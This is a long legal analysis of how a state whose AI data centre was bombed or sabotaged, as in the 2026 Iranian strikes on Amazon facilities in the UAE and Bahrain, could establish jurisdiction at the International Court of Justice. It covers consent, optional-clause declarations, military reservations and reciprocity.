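# How a strike on an AI facility could reach an international court

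## The data centre strikes of 2026 and the rule of consent

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. On 5 March US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Data centres hold the computers on which companies and governments store data and train and run AI models. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the Gulf strikes as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

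A state that suffers such an attack may want a court to declare it unlawful and order compensation. The obvious candidate is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. But no international court can hear a case against a state that has not consented to it. Besides proving a wrong, the struck state (the one on whose territory the facility stands) must therefore find some act or document by which the attacking state agreed to let a court judge this kind of dispute. This applies to sabotage as well as bombing, and to any AI facility, whether a data centre or the power, cables and chips that serve it.

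### What the drones and missiles hit

The war began on 28 February with US and Israeli attacks on Iran, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks across the region. Amazon said on its service dashboard that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had come down "in close proximity" to a site in Bahrain (reproduced in w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, 2026). The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026). SMEX, a digital rights organisation, lists the taxi and delivery platform Careem and two payment companies among the affected services.

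Some of the loss looks permanent. In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (each a cluster of one or more buildings). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) described the company's Bahrain region as effectively offline.

Accounts differ on the date of the UAE strikes, but 1 March has the best support. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts them before sunrise on Sunday 1 March, and UNIDIR gives the same date. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 March. The Intercept says they came three days after the bombing of Iran began, which would make it 3 March. The disagreement is probably due to Amazon's post, which went up on the afternoon of 2 March on the US west coast, when it was already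 3 March in the Gulf.

It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site that day. UNIDIR counts all three buildings as targets, while RUSI attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Iran's intent in later attacks on Bahrain is clearer, because Iran announced them. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in early April the Revolutionary Guards, the force behind the strikes, said they had targeted and destroyed Amazon's cloud centre there. They claimed another hit, with a cruise missile, on 21 July. Bahrain said it had intercepted the missile, and International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026)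 noted no change in Amazon's service levels.

Iranian state television said that the Guards had struck in March "to identify the role of these centres" in helping the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. Just Security points out that it is unclear how blowing up a building would identify its role. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* reports that Iran justified the July attack more directly, saying that Amazon supplies cloud services to US military intelligence. Amazon does hold Pentagon cloud contracts, but neither UNIDIR nor Just Security found public evidence that these particular buildings did military work. This matters because, under the law of war, an attacker may strike only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage.

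The evidence for the Tehran strikes is thinner. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, state as fact that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres on 5 March. Hickey and colleagues say "reportedly", and SMEX cites unnamed civil society reports, adding that one site may have had links to the Revolutionary Guards. The original source seems to be the nonprofit Holistic Resilience, which is named in Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*. On 11 March a missile hit a building of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the building a digital security centre, and an article on Georgia Tech's website calls it a data centre. But Iran's own military spokesman, quoted in IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), described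 it as a bank branch. To sue over an attack on an AI facility, Iran would first have to show that a strike had hit an AI facility.

Both sides are already demanding money. On 13 November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, told the UN Security Council that Iran had fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states and must pay full compensation. Xinhua's *Iran rejects Gulf states' compensation demands* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry refused, saying that states which had lent their territory to the attackers were accomplices and that Iran was the one owed reparations. A judiciary official quoted in Gulf News' *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages against the US* said Iranian courts have awarded $290 billion against the United States. Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026) reports further cases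 in US and European courts and a complaint at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981.

More strikes are possible. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November Mohsen Rezaei, chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its attacks.

The problem can also arise when no war is under way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that they should be able to do so to keep the peace. The measures it describes escalate from espionage and covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The threat is meant as a deterrent, but a state that carried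 out such a strike would be using force against a country that had not attacked it.

### Why a serious breach is not enough

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, though the Charter allows self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. International lawyers generally count at least the core of this ban, the prohibition of aggression, among the peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot contract out of. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Rwanda* (2006), the ICJ held that a rule's peremptory status does not by itself give the court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it.

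The Congo sued Rwanda at the ICJ in 2002 over what it called armed aggression, including massacres on Congolese territory. Rwanda had never generally accepted the Court's jurisdiction (its legal power to decide a given dispute between given parties), so the Congo relied on treaties that send disputes to the Court, from the Genocide Convention to the constitution of the World Health Organization. None of them gave the Court jurisdiction. Rwanda was not a party to some and had excluded the Court's jurisdiction under others, and under several the Congo had not met conditions such as trying to negotiate first. The Congo argued that Rwanda could not rely on its exclusion in the Genocide Convention, because the prohibition of genocide is peremptory. The Court agreed that the prohibition is peremptory but said this did not by itself give it jurisdiction, which always depends on consent. It ruled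 by 15 votes to 2 that it could not hear the case. The judges added that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted a court's jurisdiction.

In 1999 the Congo had also sued Uganda over the same war. That case went ahead because both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, Uganda through a declaration it deposited in 1963, more than three decades before the war. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on force, so the Congo got a judgment against one invader but not the other.

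### Four ways of consenting

Article 36 of the ICJ's Statute, the treaty that governs the Court, provides for three forms of consent, and the Court has recognised a fourth in its practice.

- *An agreement for one case.* After a dispute has arisen, the two states sign a special agreement that puts it before the Court. States do this mostly for boundaries. A government that has just bombed its neighbour's data centre has little reason to sign.
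- *A clause in a treaty.* Many treaties contain a compromissory clause, an article that sends disputes about that treaty to a court or an arbitral tribunal. The consent reaches no further than the treaty does. If the treaty protects commerce or civil aviation, the claimant has to show that the strike violated the rules on commerce or aviation, and the Court cannot go on to rule separately on the Charter's ban on force.
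- *The optional clause.* Under Article 36(2) a state may deposit a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards every other state that has done the same. It may attach reservations, which are conditions or exclusions, and some governments have used them to keep military matters out.
- *Acceptance after filing.* A state may apply to the Court without any basis for jurisdiction and invite the other side to consent. Under the Court's rules the application then goes to the respondent, and nothing else happens unless the respondent agrees. France did agree when Djibouti sued it in 2006 over judicial cooperation.

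Only a treaty clause or a declaration can give the court jurisdiction over a state that is unwilling to go to court when the dispute arises, because the other two routes require the attacking state to consent after the strike.

A respondent can, however, consent informally after a case is filed, even through carelessness. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel. The Security Council recommended that the two states take the matter to the ICJ, and Britain filed on its own. Albania protested in a letter that Britain had no right to file alone, but added that it was prepared to appear. The Court held in 1948 that this amounted to consent. Britain had also argued that the Council's recommendation was enough to oblige Albania to appear. The Court did not need to decide whether it was, but seven judges wrote separately to reject the argument. The Gulf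 states have taken their demands to the Council, but on those judges' view Iran could decline to go to the ICJ even if the Council recommended it.

### From application to reparation

Without a special agreement, a state starts a case by filing an application that names the respondent, sets out the claim and identifies the basis of jurisdiction. If the Court manifestly lacks jurisdiction, it can remove the case from its list straight away, as it did in 1999 when Yugoslavia sued the United States and Spain over NATO's bombing.

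The claimant can immediately ask for provisional measures, which are interim orders made while the case is pending. On jurisdiction, the Court need only find at this stage that the texts the claimant relies on appear, prima facie (on a first look), to provide a basis for it. The claimant must also show that the rights it asserts are at least plausible, that the measures would protect those rights, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The last condition could be hard to meet after a strike on a data centre, since money can usually repair a building. The claimant would have a stronger argument if data had been permanently lost or if more strikes were threatened, and a statement like Rezaei's is the kind of evidence it would use to show such a threat.

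For decades states disagreed about whether these orders were binding. The Court ruled that they were in 2001 in *LaGrand*, a case that Germany brought over two German brothers on death row in Arizona. The Court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the second brother's execution until the case was over, but Arizona executed him the same day. The Court held that the United States had breached the order.

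This stage is attractive to claimants because the threshold is low and the order is binding. A claimant with a doubtful basis of jurisdiction may still get an order within weeks, but the order lapses if the Court later finds that it has no jurisdiction. Georgia sued Russia in August 2008, during their war, under the convention against racial discrimination. In October the Court ordered both sides to refrain from racial discrimination and from sponsoring it. In April 2011 the Court found that it had no jurisdiction because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate, as the convention required, and the order lapsed. The Court can also refuse to order measures at all, as it did in 2002 when the Congo requested them against Rwanda and the Court saw no prima facie basis for jurisdiction.

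Next the claimant files its full written case, and the respondent then has three months to raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court cannot or should not hear the case. Proceedings on the merits stop while the Court considers any objections. The Court may reject an objection, or uphold it and end or narrow the case. If an objection is too closely tied to the facts to decide early, the Court decides it at the merits stage. If the respondent does not take part, the Court can still give judgment against it, but must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded.

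At the merits stage, the claimant has to prove what happened and who did it. Bahrain or the UAE would start in a good position because the Revolutionary Guards publicly claimed responsibility for the strikes. On present evidence, Iran would have trouble proving its claims about the Tehran sites.

If the claimant wins, the Court may leave the parties to negotiate the amount of reparation and fix it only if they fail to agree. In the Congo's case against Uganda, talks broke down after the 2005 judgment, and the Court set the sum only in February 2022, nearly 23 years after the application. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion, and the Court awarded it $325 million, including $40 million for damage to property.

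### Who may bring the claim

A strike on a foreign-owned data centre injures several parties at once, and their legal positions differ.

The struck state has the most direct claim, because drones that cross its border and explode on its soil violate its own rights, no matter who owns the building. It does not have to wait for anyone to try the attacker's courts first. It is less certain how much of the owner's repair bill the state could recover on top of its own losses.

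The owner's home state may have a claim through diplomatic protection, the practice by which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals as an injury to itself. The company cannot compel its government to bring the claim. Normally the company must first exhaust the remedies in the attacking state's courts. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, proposed waiving this requirement where the victim had no relevant connection with that state. The exception would fit a company whose facility was hit by a missile fired from across a border.

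A company's home state may differ from that of its shareholders. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that Belgium said Spanish authorities had ruined. The Court rejected the claim because the wrong was to the company, so only the company's home state could bring a claim. That state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. The Court applied this rule even though Belgians allegedly owned most of the shares and Canada had stopped pursuing the matter. It left room for exceptions, chiefly where the company has ceased to exist or where the act infringed the shareholders' own direct rights.

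Under this rule, if a subsidiary incorporated in the UAE owns a data centre in the Gulf, the United States cannot claim for the damaged building merely because the parent company is American, since the subsidiary's home state is the UAE. The United States could claim for any servers the American parent owns in its own name. SMEX explains that data centres often contain the property of more than one owner, because local operators rent out space to companies that bring their own machines. It also reports damage to a UAE facility of Pure DC, a British operator, so Britain might have a claim as well. Iran's consent would still be necessary, so the United States could bring Amazon's claim against Iran before the ICJ only if it found a basis of jurisdiction that bound Iran towards the United States.

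Amazon cannot be a party to a case at the International Court of Justice, because Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states. It has a better chance of an international hearing against the states that host its data centres. Hickey and colleagues suggest that a technology company could bring an arbitration claim against its host government for failing to protect a data centre from a third country's attack, if an investment treaty between the host and the company's home state covers the investment.

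## Which states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and what they exclude

The optional clause can be the widest route to the ICJ for a government that wants to sue in its own name. Two states that have accepted the Court's jurisdiction under it without reservations can sue each other over any breach of international law, including a breach of the ban on the use of force. But fewer than two in five UN members have deposited a declaration accepting jurisdiction, and most of those have limited it in some way.

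Iceland accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026), a study of Canada's declaration, counts at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 earlier declarations of acceptance.

The Dutch government keeps a public register of most of the declarations, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*. As of August 2026 it listed no change after Iceland's, but it could have missed a later one. It omits the declarations of Italy and Latvia and still shows a German text that Germany replaced in October 2025.

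### The permanent members of the Security Council

Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. France, the United States and China each had one and gave it up.

France ended its advance acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974 because of a dispute over its nuclear tests. Australia and New Zealand had sued it in May 1973 to stop its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Court issued an interim order against the tests, even though France's declaration already excluded activities connected with national defence. France refused to take part in the case, and it has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance since it withdrew. Vanuatu sued France over two Pacific islands on 1 September 2026, and *Islands Held in Trust* (Awsaf, 2026) explains that Vanuatu had to use the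 procedure for inviting a respondent's consent after filing.

The United States withdrew its advance acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction because of a case about the use of force. Nicaragua sued it in April 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and backing an armed rebellion, and in November the Court decided that it could hear most of the claim. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, and on 7 October it gave notice to end its 1946 declaration accepting jurisdiction. The notice took effect six months later, when the case was well advanced, and in June 1986 the Court ruled for Nicaragua.

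In October 1946, China's Nationalist government made the country's only declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. The People's Republic took over China's UN seat in 1971 and told the UN in December 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has made such a declaration.

Without declarations of their own, these four governments cannot use the optional clause as claimants either. If someone sabotaged a data centre in Virginia, the United States would need another basis for taking the saboteur's government to the ICJ.

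The British declaration excludes disputes with any state that "is or has been" a member of the Commonwealth, the association of mostly former British territories. That rules out India, Canada and Australia and, on its wording, Ireland, which left in 1949. Britain does not exclude armed conflict in general, but in 2017 it excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part.

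### Data centre hosts with no declaration

Many of the countries where companies are building AI facilities have never accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, or no longer accept it. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no declaration for Israel, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil or the six Gulf monarchies (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman). That is not proof, because the database also omits Italy and Latvia, which have made declarations. But *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2024), an unofficial list from Singapore's Centre for International Law, includes Italy and Latvia but none of the countries above. Israel accepted in 1956 and withdrew in November 1985, a few weeks after the United States.

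Neither side can therefore use the optional clause to bring a case over the strikes of March 2026. The UAE and Bahrain have made no declaration, and Iran's covers only disputes about state immunity. Iran also cannot use the clause against the United States or Israel.

Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, cannot accept the Court's jurisdiction under Article 36(2), which is open only to parties to the Court's Statute. All 193 UN members are parties, according to a United Nations budget document, but Taiwan has had no UN seat since the General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. A state outside the UN can join the Statute separately, as Switzerland did in 1948, but the Security Council has to recommend the terms, and China could veto them. A 1946 Council resolution also opens the Court to states that have not joined the Statute. Taiwan would have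 to count as a state to use this route, and the UN regards it as a province of China.

### Nineteen declarations compared

The table below sorts 19 declarations by which disputes over the use of force they exclude. Most of the texts come from the Dutch Treaty Database. Germany's current declaration is in a parliamentary paper, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025), and Iceland's is in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2026).

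The last four columns cover conditions that can defeat a claim whatever it is about. Some Commonwealth members exclude disputes with other members. Some states require six months' written notice before a claimant files. Many exclude claimants that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, or only for the dispute in question. Some reserve the right to change their declarations with immediate effect. "Not stated" means the declaration does not specify when a change takes effect.

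| State and date of current text | Exclusion that bears on an attack | Bars Commonwealth members | Six months' notice before suing | Bars claimants in their first 12 months | Can change at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Armed conflict or military activity excluded* | | | | | |
| India (2019) | Hostilities, self-defence and related acts, including national security measures | Yes, and former members | No | Yes | Yes |
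| Pakistan (2017) | Hostilities, forces abroad, all national security matters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany (2025; exclusion dates from 2008) | Forces abroad, military use of German territory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greece (2015) | Military activities and measures for defence or national security | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary (1992) | Hostilities, war, self-defence and similar acts | No | No | Yes | No, six months |
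| Nigeria (1998) | Hostilities or armed conflict | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lithuania (2012) | Only operations agreed in a defence organisation such as NATO, or in the EU | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *No general military exclusion* | | | | | |
| Netherlands (2017) | None | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Japan (2015) | None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland (2011) | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| Denmark (1956) | None | No | No | No | No, five-year terms |
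| Finland (1958) | None | No | No | No | No, five-year terms |
| Belgium (1958) | None | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Australia (2002) | None | No | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Canada (2023) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland (2024, in effect 2025) | None | No | Yes | Yes | No, six months |
| Iceland (2026) | None | No | No | No | Not stated |
| United Kingdom (2017) | Nuclear weapons only | Yes, and former members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
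| *One subject accepted* | | | | | |
| Iran (2023) | Everything except state immunity | No | No | No | Yes |

A state marked "None" in the second column may still exclude some kinds of cases. Ireland excludes disputes with Britain about Northern Ireland, Japan excludes disputes about marine living resources, Australia excludes disputes about maritime boundaries, and Poland excludes disputes about boundaries, foreign debts and environmental protection. These exclusions would not normally stop a claim about a bombed building. Iceland's one limit could matter more for undersea cables, because it subjects disputes about the law of the sea to the exceptions in the UN's law of the sea treaty.

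India and Pakistan also exclude disputes under a multilateral treaty unless all the relevant parties to the treaty join the case or the government specially agrees to jurisdiction. The UN Charter is such a treaty, with 193 parties, so a claimant relying on its ban on force would face this exclusion as well as the military one.

Iran accepts only disputes about the immunity of states and their property from foreign courts and from "measures of constraint". In this branch of law, that phrase refers to steps such as freezing or seizing assets in connection with court proceedings, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a drone strike, even one on a government-owned data centre. Iran also excludes disputes with states it does not recognise, such as Israel. Equatorial Guinea's 2017 acceptance covers only disputes about the privileges and immunities of states, senior officials and state property.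 Egypt's 1957 acceptance covers only certain disputes about the Suez Canal.

### Joining after the attack

A state with no declaration could deposit one after being attacked and then sue, provided the declaration covered earlier events. Portugal sued India in December 1955, three days after accepting the Court's jurisdiction. India objected, but the Court held that a state under the optional clause must expect that a new member may sue it on the day it joins. Iran deposited its declaration on 26 June 2023 and sued Canada the next day over measures that it said violated its immunity.

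The twelve-month bar, which lawyers call an anti-ambush clause, protects against this tactic. Canada had none when Iran sued, and added one two months later. If the UAE accepted the court's jurisdiction tomorrow, it could sue the Netherlands, Denmark or Belgium immediately but would have to wait a year before suing Japan, India or Australia. Iceland is in that position now and cannot sue any of the last three until late February 2027.

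The bar on claimants that accepted the court's jurisdiction "only in relation to or for the purpose of the dispute" has no time limit. To be safe, a state that accepts jurisdiction after a strike would have to do so in general terms, which would expose it to other claims. A Gulf government might decide that suing one attacker is not worth that exposure.

### Leaving or changing the terms before a case arrives

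A state's right to change its declaration with immediate effect can matter as much as the exclusions already in force. Japan has no military exclusion today but could add one at any time, as could Canada or the United Kingdom. A government planning to sabotage a foreign data centre could therefore change its declaration before acting.

States have narrowed or withdrawn their acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction for other purposes. On 10 May 1994, two days before a controversial fishing law took effect, Canada excluded disputes about its enforcement of fishing rules in part of the north-west Atlantic. When Canadian officials seized a Spanish trawler there in March 1995, the exclusion prevented the court from deciding Spain's claim. Colombia withdrew its declaration on 5 December 2001, and Nicaragua sued it the next day. Kenya ended its acceptance in September 2021, while awaiting judgment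 in a maritime boundary case that Somalia had brought.

Kenya's withdrawal did not stop that case, because a change made after filing does not remove jurisdiction the Court already has. A struck state that can rely on the attacking state's declaration should therefore file before the attacking state can withdraw or change it.

Some states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction only if the claimant gives them six months' notice before filing. Britain introduced this requirement in 2017, and Latvia, Canada, Poland and Germany have copied it. A struck state would have to write to the attacking government, describe the dispute, say that it intended to go to the ICJ, and wait six months. During that time Britain, Canada or Germany could deposit an amended declaration that excluded the dispute with immediate effect, withdrawing its consent before the claimant was allowed to file.

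Penny concludes from this that Canada now controls whether anyone can bring a case against it under the optional clause. The British government has defended its notice rule as a chance for diplomacy before litigation, and a Canadian official gave senators a similar explanation in 2024. Penny replies that neither government dealt with the effect of combining the rule with a right to change the declaration at once. The best argument for giving these declarations some weight is political, since Canada would have to cancel its consent openly after receiving notice from a particular claimant, and do so again for each new claim it wanted to avoid. A government accused of attacking another country's infrastructure may well be willing to do that.

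A claimant might argue that such a last-minute change is invalid because it defeats the purpose of accepting jurisdiction in advance. Penny thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed, since the Court has recognised that a state may reserve the right to withdraw its declaration with immediate effect.

Germany added its notice rule on 30 October 2025. According to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026), it was reacting to a case that Nicaragua brought in March 2024 over German support for Israel in Gaza. Nicaragua had reportedly sent a diplomatic note of complaint about a month before suing. The German government told parliament that it wanted other states to hold substantive talks with it before they sued. The new text does not affect cases already under way, and Germany was still contesting jurisdiction in Nicaragua's case in September 2026 (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss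 out Gaza genocide case*, 2026).

Poland has the same notice rule, but changes to its own declaration take effect only after six months. A claimant that filed on the first day allowed would therefore be ahead of any withdrawal Poland sent after receiving notice. But the claimant cannot ask the Court for provisional measures until it has filed, so it would have to wait six months to request them even if more strikes were threatened after the first. By reciprocity, a government sued by Britain, Canada, Germany or Poland can probably insist on six months' notice too.

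Denmark and Finland have given up most of this freedom. Both accept the court's jurisdiction for five years at a time, and the term renews unless they give notice at least six months before it ends. Denmark's current term ends on 10 December 2026, so unless it gave notice by June, it is committed until December 2031. Finland's term runs until June 2028. Sweden and Norway have similar arrangements, and Switzerland must give a year's notice to withdraw. These states are the most dependable respondents in the system, though they seem unlikely to attack a data centre.

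The rule on withdrawal is less clear for the Netherlands, Belgium and the other states marked "not stated". When Nicaragua sued the United States, the Court indicated that a state must give reasonable notice before withdrawing a declaration that doesn't specify timing, but it did not say exactly how long that notice must be.

### Which military exclusions would cover a cyberattack

Most of the military exclusions would cover a missile fired openly at a data centre. Covert sabotage is harder to classify. If an intelligence agency, working from its own offices in peacetime, planted malware that shut off the cooling in a foreign data centre and ruined the machines, whether the victim state could sue would depend on the exact wording of the attacking state's declaration.

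Pakistan could contest jurisdiction most easily. Besides hostilities and "the deployment of armed forces abroad", it excludes "all matters related to the national security" of Pakistan. It would need to show only that the dispute concerned its security, not that the operation was military or that anyone used force.

India's wording is almost as broad. Its 1974 declaration excluded hostilities, armed conflicts, acts of self-defence and "other similar or related acts, measures or situations". In 2019 India added that these include measures taken to protect national security and ensure national defence. A claimant could argue that the new words only illustrate the older list, so a security measure must still resemble hostilities or self-defence in some way. India would presumably answer that it had no reason to add them except to widen the exclusion.

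Greece excludes disputes about "military activities and measures" taken to protect its sovereignty, territorial integrity or national security. How much this covers depends on whether "military" describes the measures as well as the activities. If it does, the exclusion does not cover an operation by a civilian intelligence service; otherwise, it covers almost any security operation. Greece's previous declaration, from 1994, excluded only defensive military action, and the change suggests that Greece wanted broader protection.

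Hungary and Nigeria both exclude disputes connected with hostilities and armed conflict. Hungary also excludes "other similar or related acts", so it could argue that wrecking machines with malware is similar to wrecking them with a bomb. Nigeria has no such phrase and would have to argue that the sabotage was itself hostilities or armed conflict, or was connected with them. That would be difficult for an isolated operation between states at peace, and much easier if a war was already under way. The more the claimant stresses the destruction to prove a use of force, the more it strengthens the argument that the exclusion applies.

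The first half of Germany's exclusion instead covers disputes connected with "the deployment of armed forces abroad", including decisions about deployments. The phrase has little past usage to guide its interpretation. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, points out that "deployment" is uncommon in treaties and does not appear in the UN Charter or the Geneva Conventions. For years only Germany used it in a declaration, though Romania and Pakistan have since adopted it. An air raid would be a deployment on any ordinary reading, but a hacker working from Germany, even a soldier, has not been deployed abroad.

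The second half of the German exclusion might fill part of that gap. It covers disputes connected with the use of German territory "for military purposes". Marquardt reads it as protection for Germany when it hosts other countries' forces, but the wording is not limited to foreign troops. It could also cover a missile launched from German soil or a cyber operation by a German military unit at its home base. Germany's case would be weakest for sabotage by a civilian agency, because it would have to show that the agency acted for a military purpose.

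Romania's 2015 declaration combines the two approaches. It excludes disputes over hostilities, armed conflict and self-defence, the deployment of forces abroad, and military use of Romania's territory. But it has no general phrase about national security or similar acts, so the exclusions might not cover peacetime sabotage by civilians.

Lithuania leaves the most room for a claim. It excludes only military operations that follow a consensus or unanimous decision by a security and defence organisation to which it belongs, or by an organisation with a common defence policy. This exclusion would cover a NATO or EU mission, but not a strike Lithuania carried out alone or secret sabotage its allies had never discussed.

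A few states word their exclusions differently. Honduras excludes armed conflicts and similar acts that may affect its own territory, which leaves open a claim over an attack it made far from home. Sudan excludes disputes about events during any period in which it is "engaged in hostilities as a belligerent", so a cyberattack during such a period would be excluded even if it used only civilian methods. Malta, Mauritius and Malawi mention only belligerent or military occupation, which an attack on a data centre would rarely involve.

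Secrecy could also make an exclusion awkward to use. Greece excludes measures "taken by the Hellenic Republic", and India and Hungary exclude situations in which they are or have been "involved". A government that denies involvement in the sabotage would have to argue that the exclusion covers the operation as the claimant describes it, while maintaining that the description is false. Lawyers often make such conditional arguments, but a government trying to keep an operation secret might prefer not to explain to a court how it had served national security.

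## How two acceptances are matched when the case is about force

Two states can both have declared in advance that they accept the ICJ's jurisdiction and still be unable to sue each other there. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952) the Court said it has jurisdiction "only to the extent to which the two Declarations coincide in conferring it". When one state sues another over a bombing, much of the early argument is about where their declarations overlap.

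### Finding the overlap

The Court compares the declarations as they stand on the day the claimant files. Both states must be parties to the Court's Statute on that day, and both declarations must be in force.

The Court then lets the respondent use the reservations in either declaration. In *Norwegian Loans* (1957), France sued Norway over bonds that French investors wanted repaid in gold. Norway's declaration contained no exclusion that would have helped it, but France's excluded matters that the French government itself considered to be within its national jurisdiction. Norway claimed the same right for its own government. The Court agreed by 12 votes to 3, and France lost the case.

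Bulgaria used the same argument in a case about force. Its fighters had shot down an Israeli airliner in July 1955, and the United States sued over the Americans on board. The US declaration excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". Bulgaria claimed an equal right to decide what was domestic, and in 1960 the United States dropped the case. *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Ende, 1986) reports that when the United States gave up its declaration in 1985, the State Department complained that the country had been unable to use the declaration to bring other states to court.

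Under reciprocity, a state that excludes military disputes may therefore be unable to sue a state that attacks it. If Denmark bombed a data centre in India and India sued, Denmark could rely on India's exclusion of hostilities even though Denmark's own declaration has none. Greece's exclusion mentions only Greece's measures, but a state that Greece sued would presumably substitute its own name for Greece's, as Norway did with France's reservation.

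*Interhandel* (1959) shows where reciprocity stops. Switzerland sued the United States over shares in a chemical company that Washington had seized during the Second World War as German property. The US declaration covered only disputes arising after it took effect in August 1946. Switzerland had accepted jurisdiction in July 1948, with no such limit. The United States argued that if it had been the one suing, Switzerland could have borrowed the American limit and kept out every dispute older than its own acceptance, so the United States should have the same protection. The Court refused, because the Swiss text contained no such restriction for the United States to borrow. (Switzerland lost on another ground, since the Swiss company had not finished its litigation in the American courts.)

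Many declarations also have time limits. Some cover only disputes that arose after a certain date, some cover only disputes about facts after that date, and some require both. The wording could be decisive in a case about a long campaign of strikes. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Bulgaria accepts disputes over situations that began before its declaration and continue afterwards. Spain's 1990 declaration excludes earlier events even if they continue.

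The Court also has to decide what the dispute is about, and it can reject the claimant's description. After Canada seized a Spanish trawler in 1995, Spain presented the case as one about Canada's right to act on the high seas. The Court decided in 1998 that the case was about enforcing fishing rules, a subject Canada had excluded from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. A state whose AI facility was hit by a missile would probably also fail if it tried to avoid a military exclusion by describing the strike as a breach of environmental law.

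### Nicaragua v. United States

The main precedent for a claim over an armed attack is the International Court of Justice's 1984 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, which let Nicaragua's claim against the United States go ahead even though the United States contested nearly every step.

The United States first denied that Nicaragua had a declaration. In 1929 Nicaragua had unconditionally accepted the jurisdiction of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, but it never finished ratifying the treaty it needed to join that court. Its parliament approved the treaty in 1935. In November 1939 its foreign ministry telegraphed the League of Nations that the ratification document would follow, but the League had no record of receiving it. Nicaragua's representative suggested that wartime attacks on shipping might be the reason.

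The ICJ's Statute carries over declarations made for the old court that are "still in force". The United States argued that Nicaragua's declaration could not be in force because it had never been binding. The judges replied that the declaration had been valid, though not binding, and that under the French text of the Statute it only had to be unexpired, which it was because Nicaragua had set no time limit. They reasoned that Nicaragua had supplied the missing ratification by joining the ICJ's Statute in 1945. They also relied on nearly forty years of official publications that listed Nicaragua among the states that had accepted jurisdiction, without protest from Nicaragua.

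Five of the sixteen judges voted against jurisdiction under the optional clause, and the majority called Nicaragua's situation "wholly unique". Another government with a formal defect in its acceptance should therefore not count on the Court finding jurisdiction.

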